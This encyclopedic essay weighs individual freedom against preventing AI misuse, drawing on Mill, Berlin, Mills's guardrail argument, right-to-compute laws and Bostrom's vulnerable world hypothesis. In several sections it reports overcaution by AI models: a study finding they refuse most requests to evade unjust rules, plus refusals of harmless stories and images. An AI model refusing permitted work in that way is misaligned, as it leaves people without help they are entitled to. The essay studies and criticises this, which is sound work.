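# Individual freedom and the prevention of AI misuse

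## The kinds of freedom, harm and restriction at issue

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means the use of an AI system by a person or group to harm others. It differs from accidents and from systems that act against their users' wishes, because the system does what the user asks and the problem lies with the user. Powerful general-purpose models make the problem worse, since they can give a beginner skills that used to require years of training, a paid team or a state. Companies and governments can respond by limiting what everyone may do with the technology. Such limits also burden people who have no wish to hurt anybody, and the dispute is over how much of that burden a free society should accept.

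Rules meant to prevent misuse can also restrict legitimate work, because the same request can serve either purpose. For example, someone who knows that a web server runs flawed software might ask an AI model to write an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to get in. A security engineer wants the exploit to prove to an employer that the flaw is real and, later, that the repair works. A criminal might make the same request, in the same words, to break into somebody else's machine. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in the constitution it wrote to guide them that Claude typically cannot verify who it is talking to, so whatever rule the developer sets will apply to both people.

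Anthropic restricts cyber work on Claude according to its type. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* prohibits ransomware code and mass data theft because they have almost no honest use. It classes exploits as "dual use", which Anthropic blocks by default but will unblock for defenders who apply. An individual who applies under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* must have a government photo ID ready, may have to take a live selfie, must describe the work, and must generally let the company retain data to watch for misuse. Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

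So the owners of networks gain some protection, which they will probably never notice, while the engineer loses time and privacy and has some work blocked. Other people are affected too. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that a new safeguard flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company expected to wrongly block many biology questions and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed the same difficulty with the sale of poisons in *On Liberty* (1859). If people used poison only for murder, a government could simply ban it. But people also want it for innocent and useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers affects them as well.

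### Three kinds of freedom

The engineer most plainly loses negative liberty, which Isaiah Berlin defined in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) as the area within which a person can act unobstructed by others. Berlin accepted that law must limit this area, and quoted the saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows." A burglar who wipes a hospital's records interferes with the patients' lives, so a rule that stops the burglar protects the patients' liberty as well as their safety.

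It is less obvious whether a refusal by an AI model reduces negative liberty at all. Berlin held that coercion implies deliberate interference by other human beings, and that mere inability to do something is no loss of political freedom. Nobody has forbidden the engineer to write the exploit by hand, and someone who could never have written it alone may seem to have lost only some help. But Berlin also observed that people who cannot afford bread call themselves unfree, and not just poor, when they believe that other people's arrangements prevent them from getting it. By that test, a refusal from one company among several is a slight interference, and a law that forbids every company to answer, or forbids the engineer to run a model at home, is a much greater one.

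Freedom as non-domination is a different idea, which the political philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* quotes a definition on which people have this freedom when nobody has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". The standard example is a slave whose kindly master rarely interferes. The slave has a good deal of negative liberty from day to day but lacks freedom as non-domination, because the master could start whipping tomorrow. "Arbitrary" here means uncontrolled. Some theorists consider power controlled when effective and commonly known rules bind it, while others require that the people subject to it share in controlling it.

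Autonomy is a person's capacity to form and act on their own judgments and purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires behind the action are one's own.

A restriction can reduce one of these kinds of freedom without reducing another. Suppose an elected legislature passes a narrow, public law against supplying exploits for the control systems of power grids, and independent courts apply it. The engineer has less negative liberty, but no official gains the power to interfere at will. Preventing arbitrary power is valuable, but it cannot be all that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a community where known, non-arbitrary rules regulate life down to the tiniest detail. Its members are free from domination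 but have hardly any choices left, and most people would not want to live there.

Suppose Anthropic approves the engineer and every request goes through. The engineer's negative liberty is intact, but the program's terms still allow the company to narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Because the policies are public, that condition limits the company's discretion somewhat. But the same company writes the policies and decides who has broken them, so a theorist who asks for shared control will find little of it here. An engineer who can take the work to a comparable supplier depends less on Anthropic and is much less subject to its power.

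A model can undermine a person's autonomy without refusing a request. Suppose it plays on the engineer's fears with one-sided answers until the engineer drops the project. The engineer still has the same options, but the decision is no longer really the engineer's. Anthropic's constitution rules out this kind of manipulation, which it describes as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency. An open refusal, by contrast, removes an option but leaves the person's judgment alone.

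### Harm to others, and the risk of it

Mill's harm principle, the usual starting point for deciding when a restriction is legitimate, holds that society may use power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others. The principle rules out paternalism, which is compelling people for their own good. A government that follows it may warn an adult who wants help planning a dangerous solo climb, but may not block the help for the climber's sake. The principle also rules out restricting something merely because it offends people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* interprets Mill as saying that a harm must set back important interests to which people have a right, so a story that only disgusts its readers does not qualify. Mill made an exception to the rule against paternalism for contracts of self-enslavement, and to the rule about offence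 for public indecency.

McLeod (2025) separates the principle into two claims. The first is that preventing harm to others, or a significant risk of it, is a reason for coercion, though other reasons may outweigh it. The second is that in a civilised community, nothing else is a reason for coercion. Only the second is controversial, and it has little bearing on the dispute over AI misuse. Almost everyone agrees that stopping a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic is a reason to restrict somebody. They disagree about whom to restrict, what evidence is needed and what losses are acceptable. Mill is less help with these questions because he held that harm to others never automatically justifies interference.

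The principle's wording also leaves unclear whether a person may be restricted only to stop that person from doing harm, or to stop harm whoever does it. The difference matters for the engineer, who was never going to attack anyone. On the narrower reading, the engineer can object in principle to any general block on exploits. On the wider reading, the block may be legitimate, and the engineer's objection is to the burden it imposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the wider reading fits Mill better, because he thought the law could compel people to rescue others from dangers they had not caused. Most restrictions on AI also depend on the wider reading.

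Mill also left open how probable a harm must be. The same entry suggests that the required probability should fall as the possible harm grows. One way to make this exact is to multiply the probability by the size of the harm and intervene when the product passes a fixed level. A society that would intervene at a one-in-ten chance of ten deaths, an expected loss of one life, would then also intervene at a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. This seems reasonable over a moderate range. At a billion deaths, though, a one-in-a-billion chance is enough, and nobody can measure odds that small or show that an everyday activity falls below them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns this end of the scale, where the harm is enormous and any given person is very unlikely to cause it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point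 make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

### Answering for the past and preventing the future

People who argue about misuse often confuse two senses of responsibility. Someone is responsible for a past act when it is right to blame them, punish them or make them pay for the damage. Responsibility for preventing a future act is a duty to take precautions, which someone can have even if no one has done wrong yet. If someone breaks into a network with an exploit that a model wrote, the burglar is to blame for the break-in. The company that made the model may have had a duty to make the break-in harder, and if it neglected that duty it may deserve some blame too, though ordinarily less than the burglar. Anthropic's constitution similarly treats a locksmith who breaks into a house as more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking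 to a student who then breaks into a house.

Mill thought governments should both prevent and punish crime, but that the power to prevent it was far more open to abuse. He observed that an official could fairly describe almost any legitimate freedom as making some offence easier. For poisons, he proposed a register in which the seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. Buyers could still get the poison and would lose only the chance to use it undetected. Mill rejected requiring every buyer to bring a medical certificate, because this would make honest purchases always expensive and sometimes impossible. Anthropic's verification scheme collects information much as the register would, but for an engineer whose application fails, it works more like the certificate requirement.

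Precautions can also apply only to people with a certain record. Mill would have let the law place a special restriction on anyone convicted of violence while drunk, so that they could be penalised for getting drunk again. He objected to closing beer houses to reduce temptation, partly because it inconvenienced everybody on account of the few who would abuse them. A first-time attacker has no conviction for an AI developer to act on, which is one reason restrictions on AI tend to apply to whole classes of users.

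### The restrictions under debate

In *Technology, liberty, and guardrails*, the philosopher Kevin Mills (2024) uses "guardrails" to mean limits on a technology's capabilities that prevent people from misusing it. He adds that misuse is always relative to some standard, which someone has to choose. Guardrails are only one kind of restriction, and the others affect different people.

| Restriction | Whom it touches | What a law-abiding person may lose |
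|---|---|---|
| Refusals built into a model | Users who ask that model for certain things | Some answers from that product |
| Identity checks | Users who want the restricted abilities, or all users if the check is general | Anonymity, time, and access if they fail the check |
| Monitoring of conversations | Everyone who uses the service | Confidential use of it |
| Monitoring of life in general | Everyone, including people who never use AI | Privacy at home, at work and in company |
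| Limits on publishing models | Developers, and those who would download and alter their models | A system that runs outside the developer's control |
| Controls on chips | Makers and buyers of advanced processors, and indirectly their customers | Cheap or plentiful computing power |
| Bans on development | Developers, and everyone who would have used the result | The technology and its benefits |

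These restrictions limit liberty to very different degrees, and the number of people affected explains only part of the difference. A refusal removes one kind of answer from one product, and the user can often get that answer from a textbook, a colleague or another model. People can't avoid general monitoring of their lives by going elsewhere. A ban on development might deprive millions of people of something useful without monitoring private citizens at all.

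The kind of liberty also matters. Mill's defence centred on conscience and expression, tastes and ways of life, and association, because these shape who someone becomes. A one-way street also restricts liberty, but not in a way that affects who someone becomes. Asking an AI in private about an illness or a religious doubt is close to the liberties Mill cared about most. Buying ten thousand processors looks more like trade, which he thought society could rightly regulate, although he also held that a rule meant to stop people from getting a product infringes the buyer's liberty. On this ranking, reading people's conversations needs a much stronger justification than licensing large purchases of chips, even if both would prevent the same harm.

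People take four positions on which of these measures to adopt. Some would leave the tools unrestricted and punish those who misuse them. Others would monitor everyone so that the authorities can stop a catastrophic act before it happens. A third group would control developers and access, for instance by giving vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets. A fourth would strengthen defences, such as software security and protection against disease, so that misuse does less damage.

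## The case for leaving powerful tools in people's hands

People who would leave AI tools unrestricted and punish those who misuse them usually start from a presumption of liberty. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict others, as Mill did in *The Subjection of Women* (1869). The presumption matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If nobody can show whether running a particular model at home endangers other people, people stay free to run it.

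Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, argue in *Right to Compute Explained* that lawful computing should be "presumed free" unless the government has a narrow and compelling reason to limit it. They point out that Americans did not need permission to own and experiment with printing presses or personal computers. As an example of an infringement, they describe officials forbidding a family to run a home server or local AI system without special approval.

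According to CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?*, Florida's attorney general is trying to stop OpenAI from developing its AI products until a court determines that they are safe. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so whichever side bears the burden of proof will often lose.

The presumption also reflects a view about what government is for. *The Technology of Liberalism* contrasts maximising welfare by whatever means with giving each person a sphere that others may not enter and accepting what happens inside it. Someone who maximises welfare would withdraw an AI model as soon as its total harm exceeded its total benefit. A liberal who holds the second view would first ask whether the people about to lose the model have invaded anyone else's sphere, and nearly all of them have not. Few actual liberals hold that view in its pure form. Mill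 defended liberty largely by its good consequences, so evidence of bad ones counts against his argument.

### Why the law usually waits

Most cars can break the speed limit, and anyone can buy a kitchen knife sharp enough to kill. Governments mostly let people own such things and prosecute those who misuse them. Police also stop some crimes before they happen, but in a liberal legal system they normally need evidence against a particular person, such as messages that reveal a plot.

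A tool that will not perform an act takes away a choice that the threat of punishment leaves with the person. A trial can also settle matters that a tool can't. The prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did, and the defendant may argue self-defence, or that breaking the rule was the only way to save somebody. Some laws also deserve to be broken. In the 1850s, American law made it a crime to help people escape from slavery, and those who helped anyway used wagons and boats that worked whether or not the trip was legal.

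AI models can refuse to help people break rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how well they tell good rules from bad ones. The researchers had a language model write 1,290 requests for help breaking a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and properly applied. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule's content was indefensible, it was applied unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The authorities ranged from national governments to landlords, and one request came from a journalist under authoritarian censorship. Automated checks removed cases where a reasonable person could have defended the rule. The researchers then gave the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Grok 4.

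The models refused 75.4% of the requests to get around defective rules. They treated these requests a little differently from the control cases, helping with 24.6% of them compared with 4.2% of the controls. Dangerous subject matter explains part of the caution, but the models still refused 59.6% of the time when a helpful answer needed no dangerous knowledge. In 57.5% of the defective-rule cases, their responses discussed whether the rule deserved to be followed, but they usually still refused.

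The headline figure somewhat overstates the loss to users. Pattison and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal whenever the user still could not do what they had asked, even if the model offered sympathy and a legal alternative. A tenant who learns where to file a discrimination complaint has gained something. The grading model also classified about 70% of the unhelpful answers as citing some harm apart from the broken rule. The researchers think this is too high, but it leaves uncertain how many refusals were based on the rule alone. More permissive models would not solve the problem either. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the defective-rule requests, but also with a third of the requests to evade fair rules.

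### Mills's argument about guardrails

Kevin Mills accepts that a developer can have excellent reasons to build guardrails, and is sometimes morally obliged to. He objects to developers having unrestricted authority to impose them. Taken together with a talk he gave in 2023, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. Guardrails stop people from pursuing some ends that they are morally free to pursue.
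2. A few companies control the technology, so the public has to use it on their terms.
3. An unrestricted authority to close off people's legitimate ends is incompatible with proper respect for their freedom.
4. Two purposes are compatible with that respect: preventing accidental misuse, and preventing people from using the technology to violate other people's rights, so long as the means are proportionate.
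5. So developers should impose guardrails for those two purposes only.

Mills accepts the price, which is that developers will release technologies that some people will inevitably misuse.

Mills's second premise comes from his own experience. In The Phillipian's *MIT Postdoctoral Associate Kevin Mills Explores Ethics of Moral Guardrails* (2023), he recalls that he could "poke around under the hood" of the computers he grew up with in the 1990s. Few people can do the same with AI, because training a large model takes computing power and data they lack. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control, weaken this premise, though their users still depend on someone else to train them.

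The fourth premise is easy to defend. Someone about to make toxic gas by mixing two cleaning products only wants a clean bath, so a warning or a block serves their purpose. Nobody is entitled to violate another person's rights, so a guardrail that stops only such violations takes away nothing the violator had a right to.

The third premise is more doubtful, because developers have freedom too. A printer may decline to print a pamphlet, and a company could likewise say that it is declining to write certain things and leaves its users as free as before. Whether that answer works depends on the second premise. Societies limit the right to refuse service when people have no alternative, which is why an electricity company can't cut off customers whose politics it dislikes. If a user can switch to a rival model in five minutes, an overcautious guardrail is closer to a product defect, but if every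 leading company adopts the same guardrail, or the state requires it, Mills's complaint is much stronger. Someone could also accept the third premise and reject the conclusion, since published rules and independent appeals would restrict a developer's authority without confining it to two purposes.

Companies tend to present extra guardrails as good deeds. The Tang Institute's *Moral Guardrails in ChatGPT* reports that Mills asked whether guardrails are ever praiseworthy in the way that running into a burning building to save the cats is. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because the rescuer takes the risk personally, while a developer that adds an unnecessary guardrail puts the burden on its users.

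### Insults, self-harm, biology and security research

Under Mills's two purposes, what a user plans to do with a model's output matters much more than how nasty it is. A developer should let the model write a rude poem about a senator, because the user who wants it has made no mistake and violates nobody's rights. The Tang Institute describes ChatGPT refusing to write a story about the covid vaccine causing major health issues. Time's *The Future of Censorship Is AI-Generated* discusses Google's Gemini refusing to generate images of white people, including historical figures, for which Google apologised. Both refusals would fail Mills's test. The model should refuse, however, if the user wants five hundred abusive messages to send to a former partner, because harassment violates that person's rights.

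Self-harm is a harder case. An adult who asks which dose of a medicine is fatal threatens nobody else, so preventing rights violations does not justify a refusal, though preventing accidents might. Mill thought anyone could hold back a person about to step onto a bridge without knowing it was unsafe, because that person did not want to fall into the river. He thought someone who knew the risk should only be warned, unless the person was a child, delirious or too agitated to think. A developer could similarly argue that many people who ask about fatal doses are in a crisis that will pass, and that acting on the answer would not be a settled choice.

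That covers many real conversations, but only by stretching "accidental misuse" to include deliberate acts by people in distress. It does not cover a terminally ill adult who has thought about the act for a year. Mills's test seems to require answering that person, but a model usually can't tell them from someone in distress, so a developer has to choose which of them to fail. A consistent liberal would at least admit that the terminally ill adult loses something real if the model refuses.

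Both purposes support a guardrail on dangerous biology. An engineered epidemic would violate the most basic rights of everyone it killed, and a careless amateur could start one by accident. The guardrail must still be proportionate. Blocking detailed methods for making a virus more contagious affects very few people with an honest need, while blocking most questions about viruses affects students, nurses and worried parents, and would require much stronger evidence that the narrower block had failed. Mills's position is therefore less permissive than its slogan suggests. It allows strict guardrails on the most dangerous subjects but opposes extending them to neighbouring ones.

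In security research, people's rights are at stake on both sides. If a model refuses to write an exploit, it may hinder an attacker, but it may also leave an engineer unable to prove that a flaw is real. An attacker who doesn't need AI may then use that flaw to break in. A proportionate rule would require some attempt to distinguish the two users, for instance by verifying the engineer, before denying the exploit to both.

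No developer could apply Mills's test exactly. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model able to produce any finite string, an automatic guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. Such an algorithm exists for a ban on one particular word, but not for a ban on "outputs that somebody will use to violate another person's rights", because the same exploit can be harmless or criminal depending on facts outside the text. A developer therefore has to enforce a cruder rule, which will block some honest people and help some dishonest ones. The theorem doesn't establish how often these errors occur, and they could be rare.

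### The argument from knowledge

Mill's best-known argument for free inquiry is that whoever silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong. Silencing a true opinion denies everyone else the chance to correct a mistake, and silencing a false one denies them the clearer understanding that comes from answering it. Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, notes that Mill wanted "absolute" protection for thought and discussion but did not extend it to every kind of communication. Blasi also suggests that digital technology may have undermined some of Mill's factual assumptions about public debate.

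Applied to AI, Mill's argument from knowledge protects explanations much better than it protects finished tools. A person who asks a model how epidemics spread, or whether the official advice on one was mistaken, is engaged in the kind of inquiry Mill wanted to protect. Working ransomware contains no opinion that people could learn from refuting. Mill also accepted that circumstances can make speech punishable. He thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker could be punished for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Some scientific writing is both an explanation and a usable tool, and Mill gives little guidance on such cases.

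Guardrails on knowledge have a drawback that is hard to notice, because people don't know what a model has left out. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* observes that withholding permitted information may keep people from recognising a danger, finding a remedy or challenging a bad policy. Pattison and colleagues add a worry about public knowledge. People used to trade advice about unfair rules on open forums, where others could find it later. If they now ask a model in private and get no answer, that archive stops growing. The researchers did not measure this effect, but it would harm even people who never use AI.

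Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a broader version of the argument in his essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to early proposals to license powerful models and monitor the people who build them. He thought such measures would probably fail or backfire, concentrate power in the few organisations with full access, and risk undoing gains of the Enlightenment, when societies came to trust ordinary people with knowledge. He preferred to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave its development open. Educated people have often underestimated everyone else, and the comparison with the Enlightenment is a good reminder of that. But access to books spread over centuries, and few readers of early printed books could have used one to kill thousands of people, so the comparison can't show how much trust is safe with a much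 more powerful tool.

### Access as a condition of taking part in society

A newer argument is that people without AI would be left behind. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, observe that a technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people who lack it can't take a meaningful part in society. They ask whether generative AI is following this path. Bordoloi (2026), in *South Korea Made Generative AI a Citizen's Right*, says South Korea already treats AI as a basic right, although a government can adopt such a policy without giving anyone a right that courts would enforce. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of policy, also argues for a right to AI in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. OpenAI would gain customers from such a right.

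A right to AI can mean that nobody may stop a person from using it, which follows from the presumption of liberty. It can also mean that somebody must supply it, which would require more from taxpayers or companies than many defenders of free computing would accept. Frazier argues for this stronger right in *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*. Companies meter AI use in tokens, which are small units of text. Frazier objects that auctioning AI capacity, as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has proposed, would not guarantee anyone a supply, and recalls that rural Americans waited decades for electricity. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, similarly warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access.

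If people will soon need AI to find work, deal with officials or keep up at school, that would be a serious objection to banning general-purpose models, to requiring identity checks that people without identity documents can't pass, and to letting companies close accounts without an appeal. It would be a much weaker objection to narrow guardrails, because someone who can't get a model to write ransomware can still use it to apply for a job. The need for AI would give ordinary users a strong claim to a capable general assistant, but it would leave open whether everyone should have the few most dangerous abilities.

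### What right-to-compute laws protect

Some American legislators have tried to write the presumption of liberty into law. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) covers the private ownership and lawful use of "computational resources", which include hardware, algorithms, cryptography and machine learning. If a government restriction on these infringes people's rights to property and free expression, it must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Act defines such an interest as one of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means.

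The Act lists four examples of compelling interests:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes and similar content;
- preventing nuisances from data centres, such as noise.

The list does not mention cyberattacks or biological weapons, but it is open-ended, and a court would very likely accept both. Montana's legislators also softened the bill before they passed it. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, an earlier version required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but the final one requires only the risk management policy.

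By spring 2026 Montana was still the only state with a general right to compute. Arizona has a narrower law, and New Hampshire's legislators have turned down two proposals. The New Hampshire House passed the more recent bill in March, and the Senate sent it for further study in May (New Hampshire General Court, *HB1124*, 2026).

| State | Measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Montana | SB 212, a general right to compute | Law since April 2025 |
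| Arizona | HB 2342, which stops local governments from restricting an individual's computing at home | Law since 2025 |
| New Hampshire | CACR 6, a constitutional amendment | Rejected by the House, January 2026 |
| New Hampshire | HB 1124, close to Montana's law | Passed the House but did not become law |
| Ohio | HB 392, a general right to compute | Pending in spring 2026 |
| South Carolina | H. 4657, a general right to compute | Pending in spring 2026 |

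Barkley and Chinault stress that fraud, theft and sabotage remain illegal under these laws, and that the laws make officials regulate harmful conduct instead of computing capacity. Critics see the laws as a favour to industry. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* describes them as a way to make AI harder for states and cities to regulate while large companies race to build data centres.

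Montana's Act protects less than either side suggests. It binds only state and local government, so federal rules on chips or models would still apply in Montana. It protects only lawful purposes, and the same legislature decides what is lawful. Above all, it doesn't restrict companies, so a Montanan whose request Claude or ChatGPT refuses has no claim under the Act, although this is the situation that worries Mills. The Act most helps people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and it could matter a good deal to them if the state ever tried to require a licence.

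### When punishment comes too late

Punishment prevents crime mainly by deterring people who are considering it. In the simplest model, a rational offender commits a crime if the expected gain exceeds *p* × *S*, where *p* is the probability of punishment and *S* is its severity. A fraudster who hopes to make $10,000 and faces a one-in-ten chance of a $200,000 fine has an expected penalty of $20,000, so the fraud isn't worth committing. But a ransomware gang in a country that will not extradite its members faces a *p* close to zero, and no *S* is high enough to deter someone who intends to die in the attack. The extreme case is Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

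Courts also make offenders pay for the damage, which works for a stolen car. But no one can compensate a million dead people, and an individual attacker could not pay for a wrecked power grid. If an offender can't be deterred and the damage can't be repaired, a promise to prosecute afterwards does almost nothing for the victims. A guardrail has an advantage here because it works even if the attacker doesn't fear punishment.

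Liberals can reply that their tradition never required the authorities to wait until harm is done. Mill wrote that an official who sees someone evidently preparing a crime need not look on until it happens. Liberal states punish attempts and conspiracies, and they license explosives. Mills's allowance for proportionate guardrails is consistent with this, so a liberal can support a strict block on methods for building a pandemic virus. This concession does not extend to fraud, harassment or the great majority of computer crimes, where most offenders can be deterred, victims can recover at least some of what they lost, and a society can survive its mistakes while it learns. In those cases the liberal argument is strong, and the mere possibility of AI misuse is not enough to overcome it.

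For catastrophic harm, the reply succeeds only if the dangerous abilities are few and distinct enough to block without crippling the model's other uses, and if people preparing an attack reveal themselves in time. Both conditions are uncertain. If a model makes someone dangerous through ordinary skill at planning, coding and explaining science, no narrow guardrail will remove the danger, and a liberal must either accept the risk or restrict the general tool. A person working alone with a model on a home computer may also show no sign of preparing an attack until it begins.

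## The case for watching everyone if destruction becomes easy

If many people could prepare a mass killing unnoticed at home, a state that wanted to stop every one of them would have to know what was happening in every home. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the best-known argument for taking that idea seriously.

Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he puts down to luck. People can't put a ball back after drawing it, because they can't un-invent a technology.

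### Easy nukes

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of energy from the atom as "moonshine", went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Scientists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have had one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the physics had been different and anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

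In Bostrom's version of events, nihilists, extortionists and people who just want to see what would happen destroy many cities. The survivors abandon the remaining cities and give up glass and electricity. Governments execute people on the spot for owning banned materials, raid homes and pay informants. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns as soon as their descendants relearn how to make sheet glass and electric current.

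Nuclear bombs are hard to make because they need special material that is hard to produce. Nobody chose this fact about nature, and nobody knew it in 1933. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that energy isn't what makes the bombs expensive. Electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost around $50,000, while a large American thermonuclear bomb delivers its energy for about $8,000 per kiloton. A cheap way to make the special material would remove most of the protection that its difficulty provides.

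### What the hypothesis claims

In terms of the urn, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that there is at least one black ball. Bostrom's exact wording is that devastation will become extremely likely unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make a crime virtually impossible, even one that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
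- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, so there is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states pursue money, power and comfort, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Today's world has all three. Every government tries to prevent murder, for example, and people still commit murders in the best-run countries.

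Bostrom counts an event as devastating if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for more than a decade. With 8 billion people alive, the first threshold is 1.2 billion deaths. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the bar well below extinction because he thought a disaster of this size would be bad enough that even people who distrust governments might accept drastic measures to avoid it.

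Mass monitoring mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, one of the four kinds that Bostrom describes. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably use it to devastate civilization. The easier an attack is, the less destructive each one needs to be to qualify. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year of work. Most cities would probably survive, so this might not qualify. If they could instead make a germ that killed billions after a single release, it would easily qualify, because only one group in the world would have to succeed.

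Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Why ordinary precautions might fail

Szilard could have tried to keep easy nukes secret by asking other physicists to stop publishing. If he didn't tell them why, few would have listened, and if he did, he would have spread the secret himself. If the government then closed every physics department, physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. If 300 people know a secret and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that somebody does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Some people reveal secrets on principle. In the late 1970s the American magazine The Progressive published information about the hydrogen bomb's design, despite a legal challenge from the government, because its writer believed that secrecy protected the people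 making the weapons. Scientists abroad could also make the discovery independently. The real Szilard did persuade some colleagues to hold back work on fission before the war, so secrecy can delay the spread of a discovery, but Bostrom considers it a stopgap at best.

Controls on materials have worked much better. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he did not want to describe one way to make a bomb because it was so simple. Nielsen thinks it is lucky that plutonium is still hard to make and that governments control it. But no government could collect all the world's glass, metal and batteries, and a serious attempt would require searching people's homes anyway.

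Deterrence fails against people who don't mind dying, as the previous section showed. Bostrom's list of likely attackers also includes people who want revenge or ransom money, and the threat of prison would stop some of them. So deterrence could reduce the number of attacks considerably and still be inadequate if civilization can't survive the rest.

Another approach would be to make fewer people want to attack, such as through better mental health care or work against extremism. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would cut the risk of this kind of devastation by only 5% or 10%. The reduction is small because he is so uncertain about how destructive the technology would be. A new weapon might let an ordinary person kill anywhere from a million people to nearly everyone alive, a range of about four powers of ten, and he treats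 each power of ten as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the weapon's destructiveness falls within a band about 0.3 of a power of ten wide, which is about 7.5% of the range.

Bostrom accepts that each of these measures could work against some dangerous technologies. But none works against all of them, and nobody knows in advance what a black ball will look like. He therefore looks for a way to stop destructive acts whatever the method, and finds it in preventive policing backed by very close monitoring.

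### How many attacks monitoring would have to stop

Some invented numbers show how demanding this would be. Suppose that one in a million of the world's 8 billion people is willing to carry out a catastrophic attack. That makes 8,000 people. Suppose each of them has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in any given year. The expected number of successful attacks is then:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 × 0.001 = 8 a year

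If the attackers act independently, the chance of a year without any attack is e⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. To bring the yearly chance of an attack down to 1%, the authorities would have to reduce the expected number from 8 to about 0.01, which means stopping all but about one in 800 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Even then, the chance of at least one attack over a century would be 63%.

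The result depends heavily on how many people are willing, as the table shows. The other assumptions stay the same.

| Share of people willing | Expected attacks a year | Chance of at least one a year | Share to stop for a 1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 | 55% | 98.7% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.08 | 8% | 87% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.008 | 0.8% | None |

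Bostrom finds it "plausible" that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, but he cites no data for this. If the real figure were a thousand times smaller and the other assumptions stayed the same, the world would meet the 1% target without any new monitoring. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of success is far too low for easy nukes, where nearly everyone who tried would succeed unless stopped. The 8,000 willing people would make about 8,000 attacks in the first year, and to meet the target, the authorities could miss only one attack in 800,000.

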